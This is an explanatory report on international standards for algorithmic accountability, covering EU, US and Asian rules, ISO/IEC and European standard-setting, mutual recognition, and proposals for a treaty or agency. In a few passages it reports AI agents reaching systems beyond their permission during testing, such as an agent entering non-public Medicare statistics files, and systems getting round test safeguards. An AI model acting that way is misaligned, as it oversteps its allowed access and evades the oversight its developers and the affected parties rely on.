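# International standards for algorithmic accountability and the obstacles to joint AI safety research

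## What algorithmic accountability is, and what a shared standard would do

Algorithmic accountability is the duty of the people and organisations behind an automated system to explain and justify their conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. These systems range from software that scores and ranks loan applicants to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company may build a system in one country, host it in another and sell it worldwide. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the company then faces different rules in each place. Each jurisdiction (a state, union or region that can make and enforce its own rules) sets its own duties, and its officials' powers mostly stop at its border.

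The main proposals for closing this gap are common technical standards, a treaty with an agency to run it, a network of public institutes that test models and do research together, and national rules linked by narrow agreements. All four depend to some degree on joint safety research, because regulators in two countries can hardly hold a company to one standard if their tests of the same model disagree.

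### An actor, a forum and five questions

Many writers on algorithms borrow their definition of accountability from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a public administration study of whether the institutions of the European Union answered to anyone. Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and defined it more narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

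Publishing information does not meet this test, because no particular body has to scrutinise it. *Transparent to whom*, a 2018 article on algorithms, similarly argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. Unlike scholars who think reporting and debate are enough, Bovens also requires consequences, though he defines them broadly. Bad publicity counts, and the forum need not impose the penalty itself. An ombudsman, for example, often exposes a fault and leaves parliament to press the minister.

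Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, applied this scheme to automated systems. She collected 242 articles published between 2008 and 2018, selected 93 core ones and sorted their arguments under five points: the actor, the forum, the relationship between them, the content and criteria of the account, and the consequences. Her definition, which *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021) reproduces in full, allows for several actors and several forums over the life of one system. It also distinguishes a modular account, which covers one aspect of the system, from an integral account, which covers all of it.

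For practical purposes her scheme comes down to five questions. Who answers? To whom? For what? By what standard? With what consequences?

### One loan, three countries

Suppose a company in country A trains a model to predict whether borrowers will repay, and runs it on rented servers in country B. A bank in country C sends each loan application to those servers and rejects a woman whose score falls below the cut-off. She believes the score is wrong.

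Who answers to the loan applicant depends on which part of the decision she asks about. The bank chose to use the model and set the cut-off, the developer chose the training data, and the hosting firm in B may hold the logs. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and it arises even where everyone works under one legal system. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* discusses an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her, the safety driver was distracted, and the car's own emergency brake was switched off. Whether the driver or the company is to blame depends on which causal diagram an investigator draws. In the loan case, someone is answerable for each part of the decision, but nobody is obliged to explain the whole.

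The standard depends on where C is. If C is in the European Union, assessing creditworthiness counts as a high-risk use under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The duties for such uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If C is California, existing uses must comply with rules on automated decisions in financial services by 1 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). In a country with no AI law, the woman has only whatever protection general lending and discrimination law gives her. The standard may require little, but a lawyer in C can find out what it is.

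The second question, to whom each company is accountable, has no clear answer for the developer. The bank's forum is clearly C's courts and financial supervisor, but the developer has no obvious one. C's supervisor has the complaint but no power to search an office in A. A's supervisor could search the office, but the harm happened elsewhere and perhaps broke no law of A's. B's authorities can reach the servers but have no reason to act. The developer may therefore have three possible forums and answer to none of them, which also makes the consequences uncertain.

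A jurisdiction can try to solve this alone by applying its law to foreign companies. The AI Act can cover a company outside the EU in certain cases where people use its system's output inside the EU, as Friling Law's *Global AI Regulation* (2026) notes. For some systems built on general-purpose models, the EU's AI Office can open investigations, compel information, carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The size of the EU market gives foreign companies a reason to co-operate. A small country that adopted the same clause would have far less leverage over them.

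A shared standard would set what the developer has to record and test, and in what form, so that officials in C could read a file compiled in A. It would not by itself oblige anyone in A to hand the file over. Bovens's example of the ombudsman shows that one body can investigate and another can punish, and countries could divide the work in the same way, with A's supervisor asking the questions and C's supervisor judging the loan. The two supervisors would need common criteria and some agreement to help each other, and a technical standard supplies only the criteria.

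### The tools

Six tools recur in nearly every proposal.

Documentation is the developer's written record of a system. Colorado's May 2026 law requires developers to tell their customers a system's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. An impact assessment is a study, usually done before the system is used, of whom it could harm and how. For instance, the bank would ask whether its cut-off excludes people with short credit histories.

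An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves. An audit is an examination, ideally by an outsider, of whether an organisation or its system meets stated criteria. New York City forbids employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year.

An incident report is a notice to an authority that something has gone wrong. Redress is what the injured person gets. In Colorado, it includes a plain-language description of the system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision, correction of wrong personal data, and human reconsideration as far as commercially reasonable.

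The tools serve different parts of the accountability relation. Documentation, assessments and evaluations provide the explanation, while audits and incident reports help the forum ask questions and judge the answers. Only redress directly helps the woman who wanted the loan.

### From decisions about people to frontier models

The first international principles were written with cases like hers in mind. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its Recommendation on AI in 2019, with accountability among its principles. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Both texts cover AI broadly, but the worries behind them were largely about systems that score, rank and sort people. Neither is legally binding on the states that adopted it.

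Attention shifted to frontier AI in November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England and declared that it poses particular safety risks, including misuse, cyberattack and loss of control. The meeting commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first edition, in 2025, also covered bias, privacy and copyright. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the second edition to risks that emerge at the frontier and left the rest to a United Nations panel and others.

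Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, which suits a refused loan because the bank can reconsider it. It suits frontier models less well because nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it learned) once they have been released or leaked. Rules for these models therefore rely more on tests and plans made before release. Bovens would call some of that control, a broader concept that includes orders given in advance. But he accepts that actors who expect to be questioned later behave differently beforehand, and much frontier regulation depends on this effect.

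### Kinds of instrument, and ways of joining them

Governments and companies use four kinds of instrument, which differ in whom they bind and who can enforce them. A treaty, such as the UN framework convention on AI safeguards that Singapore proposed in September 2026, binds the states that ratify it. A statute binds people and companies inside a jurisdiction, and regulators and courts can enforce it. A technical standard is a specification, usually written by experts in a standards body, that anyone may follow. A voluntary commitment is a promise, normally by a company. Whether it amounts to accountability depends on whether any forum can question the company and impose consequences for a broken promise.

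A statute can give a voluntary standard legal effect. In October 2026 the EU published the reference of EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, which sets out how providers of high-risk systems can run a quality management system. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) explains that nobody has to use the standard, but providers who do are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Biometric Update argues that a standard can define what evidence a system must leave behind, but cannot decide who must comply, who inspects or what the consequences of failure are.

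Harmonisation, interoperability and mutual recognition are different ways of joining up national rules, although *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) treats several such terms as names for one aim, a simpler landscape of rules. Harmonisation makes the rules the same, so A and C would demand identical documentation of the loan model. Interoperability leaves the rules different but lets evidence produced for one serve another, so the developer compiles one file and each supervisor takes what it needs. Mutual recognition is an agreement to accept each other's tests or certificates without repeating them. It usually relies on conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product or organisation meets a standard, and it requires C to trust testers it does not supervise.

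Harmonisation can also set either a minimum that states may exceed or a limit that they may not. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the United States Congress, would have barred states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite that would override only weaker state laws. Both versions promise a national standard, but only the rewrite would let states add stricter rules in these areas.

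### The rules in late 2026

The table gives the main rules as of early December 2026. The European dates come from Legal 500, and the American entries come mostly from Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The Chinese entries also draw on Chee's *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (2026) and Baker Botts' *AI Legal Watch* (2026). The Japanese and South Korean rows describe the acts as their parliaments passed them.

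| Jurisdiction | Main rules | Scope | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act (2024), amended July 2026 | AI systems by risk; general-purpose models by capability | Binding, in part already; high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| United States, federal | White House Accord on Super Intelligence; framework for cybersecurity evaluations | Frontier developers | Voluntary; mandatory bills pending |
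| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act; rules on automated decisions | Large frontier developers; significant decisions about consumers | Binding since January 2026; compliance date of January 2027 for existing automated-decision uses |
| New York | RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Binding from January 2027 |
| Illinois | Annual independent compliance audits | Frontier developers | Binding; audits from 2028 |
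| United Kingdom | No general AI statute; data protection, consumer and sector law | Personal data; conduct towards consumers; regulated sectors | Binding, but not specific to AI |
| China | Interim Measures for Generative AI Services; newer rules on AI agents and human-like services | Generative services to the public; agents; human-like services | Binding; overseen mainly by the Cyberspace Administration |
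| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025) | AI research, development and use in general | In force; no penalties |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | High-impact and generative AI | Binding; administrative fines |

A regulator can be unable to enforce a law that is binding on paper. Colorado's attorney general cannot currently enforce the state's AI law. The federal Justice Department intervened in a suit against the law's predecessor, and an April 2026 court order suspended enforcement until after a ruling on an injunction. The federal government has no statute to replace such state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement as the main attempts to override them.

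### Why share a standard at all

Advocates usually give four reasons for a shared standard. One is that harm crosses borders. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister confirmed that an agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) belonging to the American company OpenAI had reached non-public files on a portal for the country's Medicare statistics. A government review found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data. As in the loan case, the injured party and the company were in different countries, but the stakes were higher. A shared standard could have set in advance what OpenAI had to report, to whom and how soon, though it would not have stopped the agent.

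The argument companies press hardest for a shared standard is that it would avoid duplicated costs. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the industry association's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in the United States in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, a figure that rests on its own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Its head, Matt Schruers, argued at a December panel that inconsistent rules weigh most on small firms. This is plausible, since small firms have fewer sales over which to spread their legal bills, but the association represents companies that pay those bills. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Utah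 legislator on the same panel, answered that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. Adopting a uniform standard too early would end those trials.

Advocates also fear regulatory arbitrage, in which a company chooses where or how to operate so that weaker rules apply. The developer in A might have chosen A for that reason. Supporters of the different proposals disagree about whether companies do this.

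The last reason for a shared standard is that countries differ in their capacity to examine AI systems. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Few governments can examine a frontier model themselves, and a small financial supervisor may lack the staff to examine even a credit model. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, complains that countries without major AI laboratories are bringing AI into public services and critical infrastructure with no say over how companies build or release it. A shared standard would let such a country rely on tests run elsewhere, but its borrowers would then depend on criteria that others chose, unless its own officials had helped write them.

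## The case for technical standards and mutual recognition

Supporters of technical standards base their proposal on the fact that countries can accept each other's evidence about AI systems even when they disagree about AI law. In the loan case, A and C could keep their own rules on credit and discrimination. They would need to agree only on how a developer records its training data, how it measures errors and who is qualified to check the results. An auditor in A would examine the developer once, and C's supervisor would accept the findings and judge them under C's law.

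The proposal would require less of governments than a treaty would. Engineers from different countries have a long record of agreeing on how to measure things, even though their legislatures disagree about how much risk to tolerate and whose rights come first. Supporters can also point out that the committees, auditors and recognition agreements already exist and have worked for other products.

### Who supports it

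*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) was an early argument that international standards could spread safe practices, help rival states and laboratories trust each other, and make development more efficient. Rivals could build trust in steps, starting by agreeing on definitions and measurements in a committee. Governments took a similar approach to protecting the ozone layer, setting a framework in the Vienna Convention before agreeing on the Montreal Protocol. A laboratory that publicly commits to a standard also reveals something about its methods without publishing its models.

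Cihon expected governments to write voluntary standards into laws, treaties and purchasing rules, and customers to demand them, so adoption would not depend on goodwill. Standards bodies had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries. He acknowledged that market pressure would not reach basic research, which is too far from any sale. This gap is serious for frontier AI. Biometric Update notes that when the OpenAI agent reached Australia's Medicare files, the company was still testing the system and no customer had it.

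Support for international AI standards has widened since 2019. The OECD's AI Recommendation asks governments to promote global technical standards developed by consensus among many parties, and the OECD also runs the reporting framework for the G7's voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct. The International Chamber of Commerce, a worldwide business association, warns that differing national AI standards already raise its members' costs. In the summer of 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, backed a global standards body, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, urged the United States to lead on shared international standards for frontier models. Business groups and laboratories stand to benefit, because they would save money on duplicate checks and probably help write the rules.

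Companies are unsure which AI standards to follow and which auditors to hire, according to Faveri and colleagues, who cite a dataset of over 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. More standards would not necessarily reduce this confusion. Faveri and colleagues recommend that several countries write the same standards into their own regulations, which would require governments to choose a few and drop the rest.

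### How ISO and IEC make a standard

Most of these standards come from two organisations based in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. The committee's members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as the British Standards Institution for the United Kingdom.

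A standard usually starts when a national body proposes it. Enough participating countries must support the proposal, and at least five must promise to send experts. Those experts, many of whom work for companies, write the first drafts in a working group. The committee then circulates a draft, and national bodies comment until the chair judges that there is consensus, which means that no important party has a sustained objection, even if agreement is not unanimous.

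All ISO and IEC members can vote on the resulting draft international standard. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative, not counting abstentions. For example, if 22 of 30 participating members approve the draft, it meets the first condition. But if three of 10 other voting countries join the eight opponents, 11 of the 40 votes are negative and the draft fails. The committee can then revise it and hold a further vote. The whole process commonly takes about three years.

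No country has a veto, and China, the United States and Luxembourg have one vote each. Influence over the text is less equal, because a country that sends twenty experts to the working group will shape more of it than one that only votes at the end.

### From a standard to a certificate

ISO and IEC published their main AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It sets out what an organisation must have to manage AI, including a policy, named responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a way to correct faults. Two companion standards followed in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on impact assessments, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the firms that audit organisations against 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI.

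In the loan case, the developer in A would set up a management system that meets 42001 and might use 42005 for its impact assessment. It would then hire a certification body, an auditing firm that reviews documents, interviews staff and issues a certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. A's accreditation body, which supervises auditing firms, would assess this one against 42006. Accreditation bodies in different countries inspect one another and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent, under an arrangement that the International Accreditation Forum ran for many years. The bank in C could therefore rely on a certificate from A.

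C's financial supervisor could not rely on the certificate in the same way, because the arrangement binds accreditation bodies and the supervisor has not signed it. The supervisor may accept the certificate, ignore it or ask for more. Full mutual recognition therefore usually needs an agreement between governments as well as a standard.

A harder objection is that the certificate covers how a company works, not whether its product is any good. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own objectives and choose its controls, as long as it justifies the choice. A developer could document every step carefully and still sell a model that wrongly rejects many applicants. In a well-known medical case, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse held a European certificate for its quality system while it filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Its auditor, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, had reviewed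 documents and made announced visits but had not tested the implants. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it was certified to 42001. In 2026 it reported that systems under evaluation had reached outsiders' computers after a configuration error, a kind of mistake that certification does not guarantee against.

Supporters can answer that standards may also set requirements for products. Cihon distinguishes process specifications from product specifications, such as those for robustness or fail-safe design. A product standard for credit models could limit the gap in error rates between groups of applicants. But the committee would then have to decide how large a gap is fair, which is the sort of question the proposal was supposed to leave to legislatures. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, makes this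 point about the EU, arguing that defining bias or fairness is a political act even when engineers do it. A product standard would also need tests that give the same result in different countries, which is another difficulty. The proposal is therefore strongest for records, terms and audit methods, and weaker for limits on harm.

### The push from trade law

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives states a legal reason to use international standards. Under Article 2.4, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on the relevant international standard, if one exists or is nearly finished, unless that standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A rule that follows the standard for a purpose such as safety is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, unless another member proves otherwise.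 Article 6 requires members to accept, whenever possible, foreign test results and certificates that give equivalent assurance.

Peru won a WTO case against the EU under Article 2.4 in 2002. An EU regulation let sellers use the name "sardines" only for a species that lives mainly in European waters. An international food standard allowed the name for other species too, with a qualifier such as the country of origin. The WTO's judges found that the EU should have based its regulation on the standard.

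A government that ignored ISO/IEC standards could face a similar complaint over a medical scanner that contains AI. The loan model probably falls outside the agreement, which covers goods, because the bank buys it as an online service. WTO rules on services impose much weaker requirements on standards. The WTO has also lacked a working appeals body since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can stall the ruling by appealing. Trade law therefore gives regulators a good reason to start from an international text, but few have reason to fear a penalty if they do not.

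### How the EU gives a standard legal force

The EU ties standards to law more closely than any other large jurisdiction. Since 1985, its legislators have often written only the essential requirements for a product into law and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. The AI Act does the same for high-risk systems. For example, it requires risk management but leaves the details of what adequate risk management involves to the standards.

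The European Commission outlined the process in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. The Commission sends a formal request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and national standards bodies comment and vote. The Commission then checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Providers who follow the text can then rely on a legal presumption that they comply, called the presumption of conformity.

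The presumption shifts the burden of proof. A provider that shows compliance another way must persuade the authorities that its method is good enough. An authority can still act against a provider that followed the standard if it can show that the system breaks the law. Parliament or a member state can also object to a standard after publication, and the Commission may then withdraw the reference to it.

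The effect extends beyond the EU because CEN's members come from 34 countries, including the United Kingdom and Turkey, and CEN's rules require them to adopt each finished European standard as a national one. The presumption, however, applies only under EU law.

The European committee JTC 21 wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286, instead of adopting the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The EU AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 was designed to help an organisation pursue its own objectives responsibly. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the European standard to Article 17 of the Act, which sets the quality management duties. A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 brings no presumption of conformity with the Act, so a company that sells worldwide may need to meet both standards.

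Corporate Europe Observatory points out that providers of most high-risk systems assess their own conformity, so outside audits play a smaller part than the usual account of standards suggests. The developer of the credit model would check its own compliance with the standards and sign a declaration. If C were outside the EU and wanted to rely on European compliance, it would often have only that declaration and no independent certificate to recognise.

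The method does not yet cover frontier models. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. The Commission instead points companies to a code of practice, which does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### Late standards and a postponed law

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. Kroet (2025), in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, had already reported that the two bodies expected to finish in 2026.

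A European draft normally goes through an Enquiry, in which national members comment and vote, and then a Formal Vote on the revised text. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to catch up by letting AI drafts skip the Formal Vote after a positive Enquiry, with the committee dealing with the comments in the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This saves months, but companies may have to follow a text with known faults. The first standard seems not to have taken the shortcut, since its catalogue entry lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

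The table shows four of the standards. The dates come from Digital Policy Alert, a regulation database, and from the drafts and catalogue entries: CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

| Standard | Subject | Start of Enquiry | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 30 October 2025 | Adopted 12 July 2026; legal effect from 14 October 2026 |
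| prEN 18228 | Risk management | May 2026 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 7 May 2026 | Planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 28 May 2026 | Planned for May 2027 |

EN 18286 took legal effect 41 months after the Commission's first request. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in development.

Legislators gave the delay in standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring were due in August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the extra time is meant to let the standards and other support arrive before the duties apply. If the logging standard appears in May 2027 and the Commission takes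 three months to review it, as it did with EN 18286, providers of listed uses will still have only about three months to apply it.

The EU could have applied the Act's duties without waiting for standards, because the duties are in the Act itself and the Commission can, in some circumstances, write common specifications to replace missing standards. Legislators chose instead to protect companies from having to comply without detailed guidance. As a result, protection under the Act starts sixteen months late for people like the woman in the loan case, at least in part because private committees missed a deadline.

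Standard-setting is generally slow. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that an average European standard takes six years. The Commission proposes to cut this to four, with clearer deadlines, clearer rules on when it may use common specifications, and wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system under defined conditions. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree. Even four years is a long time for a standard that names particular tests or safeguards. A management standard stays current longer because it specifies less about technology, but this raises the earlier objection that such standards address process rather than outcomes. The World Bank has advised governments not to wait for standards to mature before they act.

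### Who sits on the committees

If standards can decide what a law requires, it matters who writes them. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, joined the European and international committees through the British Standards Institution in March 2026. Its account, *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026), found that the meetings were open in principle but full of company representatives, because few public-interest groups can spare the time or the technical staff. Corporate Europe Observatory reached a similar conclusion from interviews with more than ten participants, and named Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google among the companies most involved.

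The European Commission (2025) answered that groups representing consumers, trade unions, children's rights and equality bodies take part in the AI work much more than in work on other product safety laws. Both accounts may be accurate, since such groups can be more numerous than usual and still be heavily outnumbered. The Commission told the campaigners that it holds no documents on the experts' affiliations, and the European Ombudsman notes that JTC 21 shares its minutes and participant lists only among participants, so outsiders cannot settle the point by counting.

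The process for writing European AI standards is hard to hold to account, even though the standards are meant to help hold AI companies to account. The European Commission comes closest to overseeing it. The Commission receives a report every six months, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. It can also refuse to cite a standard. But its seven representatives in JTC 21, the committee drafting the standards, are observers without votes, and it says it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make sure that the standards bodies work more openly (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

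In 2019, Cihon complained that the leading AI research organisations most concerned about risk were absent from the standards committees. Companies have expertise that no regulator can match, and a standard they had no part in writing might be unworkable. Paying for other participants and publishing the minutes is probably a better remedy for industry influence than excluding companies, which would leave the committees short of knowledge.

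Poorer countries face a similar difficulty because, although they can join ISO and vote, many have few experts to send. Their attendance is better at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, which is writing security standards for AI agents. Biometric Update reports that 29 of the 42 state delegations at the responsible group's June 2026 plenary came from countries that borrow from the World Bank, including 17 from sub-Saharan Africa. This attendance shows that wide participation is possible, though not who wrote the drafts.

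### Two precedents

The best precedent for accepting foreign tests comes from chemicals. In 1981 the OECD's members adopted a binding decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice, every other member must accept the data when it assesses the chemical. A national authority inspects the laboratories, and teams from other countries check the authority. Non-members have been able to join since 1997, and India, Brazil, South Africa and Singapore are among those that have. In 2019 the OECD estimated that the system saves governments and industry a net €309 million or more a year, mostly by avoiding repeated tests.

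The system leaves each government's law alone. Two countries may read the same toxicity study, and one may ban the chemical while the other allows it. Supporters want much the same arrangement for AI, but the comparison is weaker for testing. Developers update AI models often, whereas a chemical stays the same. Toxicologists also had established methods before the OECD wrote its guidelines, while researchers still argue about what many AI tests measure.

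A closer parallel is the Common Criteria, a set of requirements for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards and firewalls, which ISO and IEC also publish as a standard. Under a recognition arrangement that dates from 1998, just over thirty countries accept each other's certificates. Some, such as Finland and Greece, have no certification scheme of their own and only accept certificates from elsewhere. A country in C's position could benefit in the same way without building a laboratory.

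Evaluations under the arrangement come in seven levels of rigour, and members once recognised each other's certificates up to level four. In 2014 they cut this to level two for most products, and kept recognition at higher levels only for types of product with detailed requirements that members had written together. One purpose was to make results more comparable between laboratories. Tests of what a frontier model could do in the hands of an attacker are likely to be among the more demanding, so mutual recognition of them may depend on similarly detailed agreement.

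A shared standard does not guarantee mutual recognition. China has adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard but has not joined the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, so Chinese and American evaluators can work from nearly the same requirements without either government having to accept the other's certificates.

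## The case for a treaty and an international agency

A country can adopt a technical standard without taking on any obligation to other governments, as China's use of the Common Criteria shows. Supporters of a treaty think this is tolerable for some kinds of AI but dangerous for others. If a country lets its banks use a bad credit model, most of the victims live in that country. But an agent that breaks out of a test in one country can enter computers in another, and a stolen copy of a frontier model can run anywhere. Supporters argue that the most careless country able to build such systems limits how safe every other country can be.

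Governments may all see the need to limit frontier AI development and still fail to act. Suppose limits would cost each of two countries 4 units in lost growth, and avoiding a disaster is worth 10 to each, but only limits in both countries would avoid it. If both adopt limits, each gains 6. A country that adopts them alone loses 4. Each will therefore act only if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to do the same, and inspections could create that confidence where promises could not. Now suppose a country that cheats while its rival holds back gains a lead worth 7. It will cheat even if it trusts the rival completely, unless it expects a penalty of more than 1. These two problems are the argument for binding duties, a body that checks compliance, and consequences for violations.

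The figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on the value of 10 given to avoiding the danger. A government that thinks the danger is remote might set that value at 3, and then no inspection regime would persuade it to give up 4. Opponents of a treaty often doubt that the danger is large, as well as that agencies are useful.

### The Finnish-Norwegian Call

On 21 September 2026 Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They cited recent cases in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They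 want governments and regional organisations to co-ordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026).

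The first signatories were 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. Most were European, but Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed. By November more than 30 countries backed the text, according to Regroup Playbook, a policy newsletter. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by the day after the launch.

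Some of the absentees had their own plans. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global agreement while Britain chairs the G20, and in November British and Norwegian ministers agreed to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*). France has promoted a Paris Call for AI Security. The absence of the United States and China matters more, because most frontier developers are based there. President Trump told the General Assembly that week that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

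The Call creates no legal duties, so a company need not run a "mandatory" test until some legislature requires it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call sets no thresholds and establishes no agency, so governments would have to negotiate both. The signatories want tests before deployment, but the OpenAI agent reached Australia's Medicare portal during testing. A treaty written to prevent such cases would also have to cover development, which is harder to observe from outside and which companies guard more closely.

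Other critics think the signatories should ask for something else first. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing European legislation and anti-hacking laws, and by threatening executives with prison. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, also wants faster action. He says in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) that every country should immediately license AI developers and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements.

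Recent experience supports the complaint about speed. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), a petition by scientists and public figures, argued that only an international agreement would suffice and asked governments to conclude one by the end of 2026. That deadline is weeks away, and no such agreement exists. Treaty supporters can reply that governments can enforce their own rules while they negotiate, and that European fines do little about a developer with no European business.

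### Conventions and frameworks at the UN

Two signatories of the Call want to go further than exploring. At the General Assembly in September, President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a common international legal framework, and Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Such a treaty sets out principles and permanent institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* compares the proposal to the UN convention on climate change.

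The climate convention is a mixed precedent for an AI treaty. It opened for signature in 1992 and has near-universal membership, but its first binding emission targets, agreed in Kyoto in 1997, took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified them. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer came about two and a half years after the Vienna Convention, partly because there were few producers and substitutes were available. Frontier AI also has few producers, but nobody has a substitute for a more capable model that its developer and its government both want.

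Balakrishnan proposed starting with scientific co-operation among governments that disagree about the rules. He thought it was too late for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, this co-operation would mean building a shared understanding of capabilities and risks, comparable tests, and a quick way to report serious incidents across borders. It would also give states a reason to keep talking before they accept any limits.

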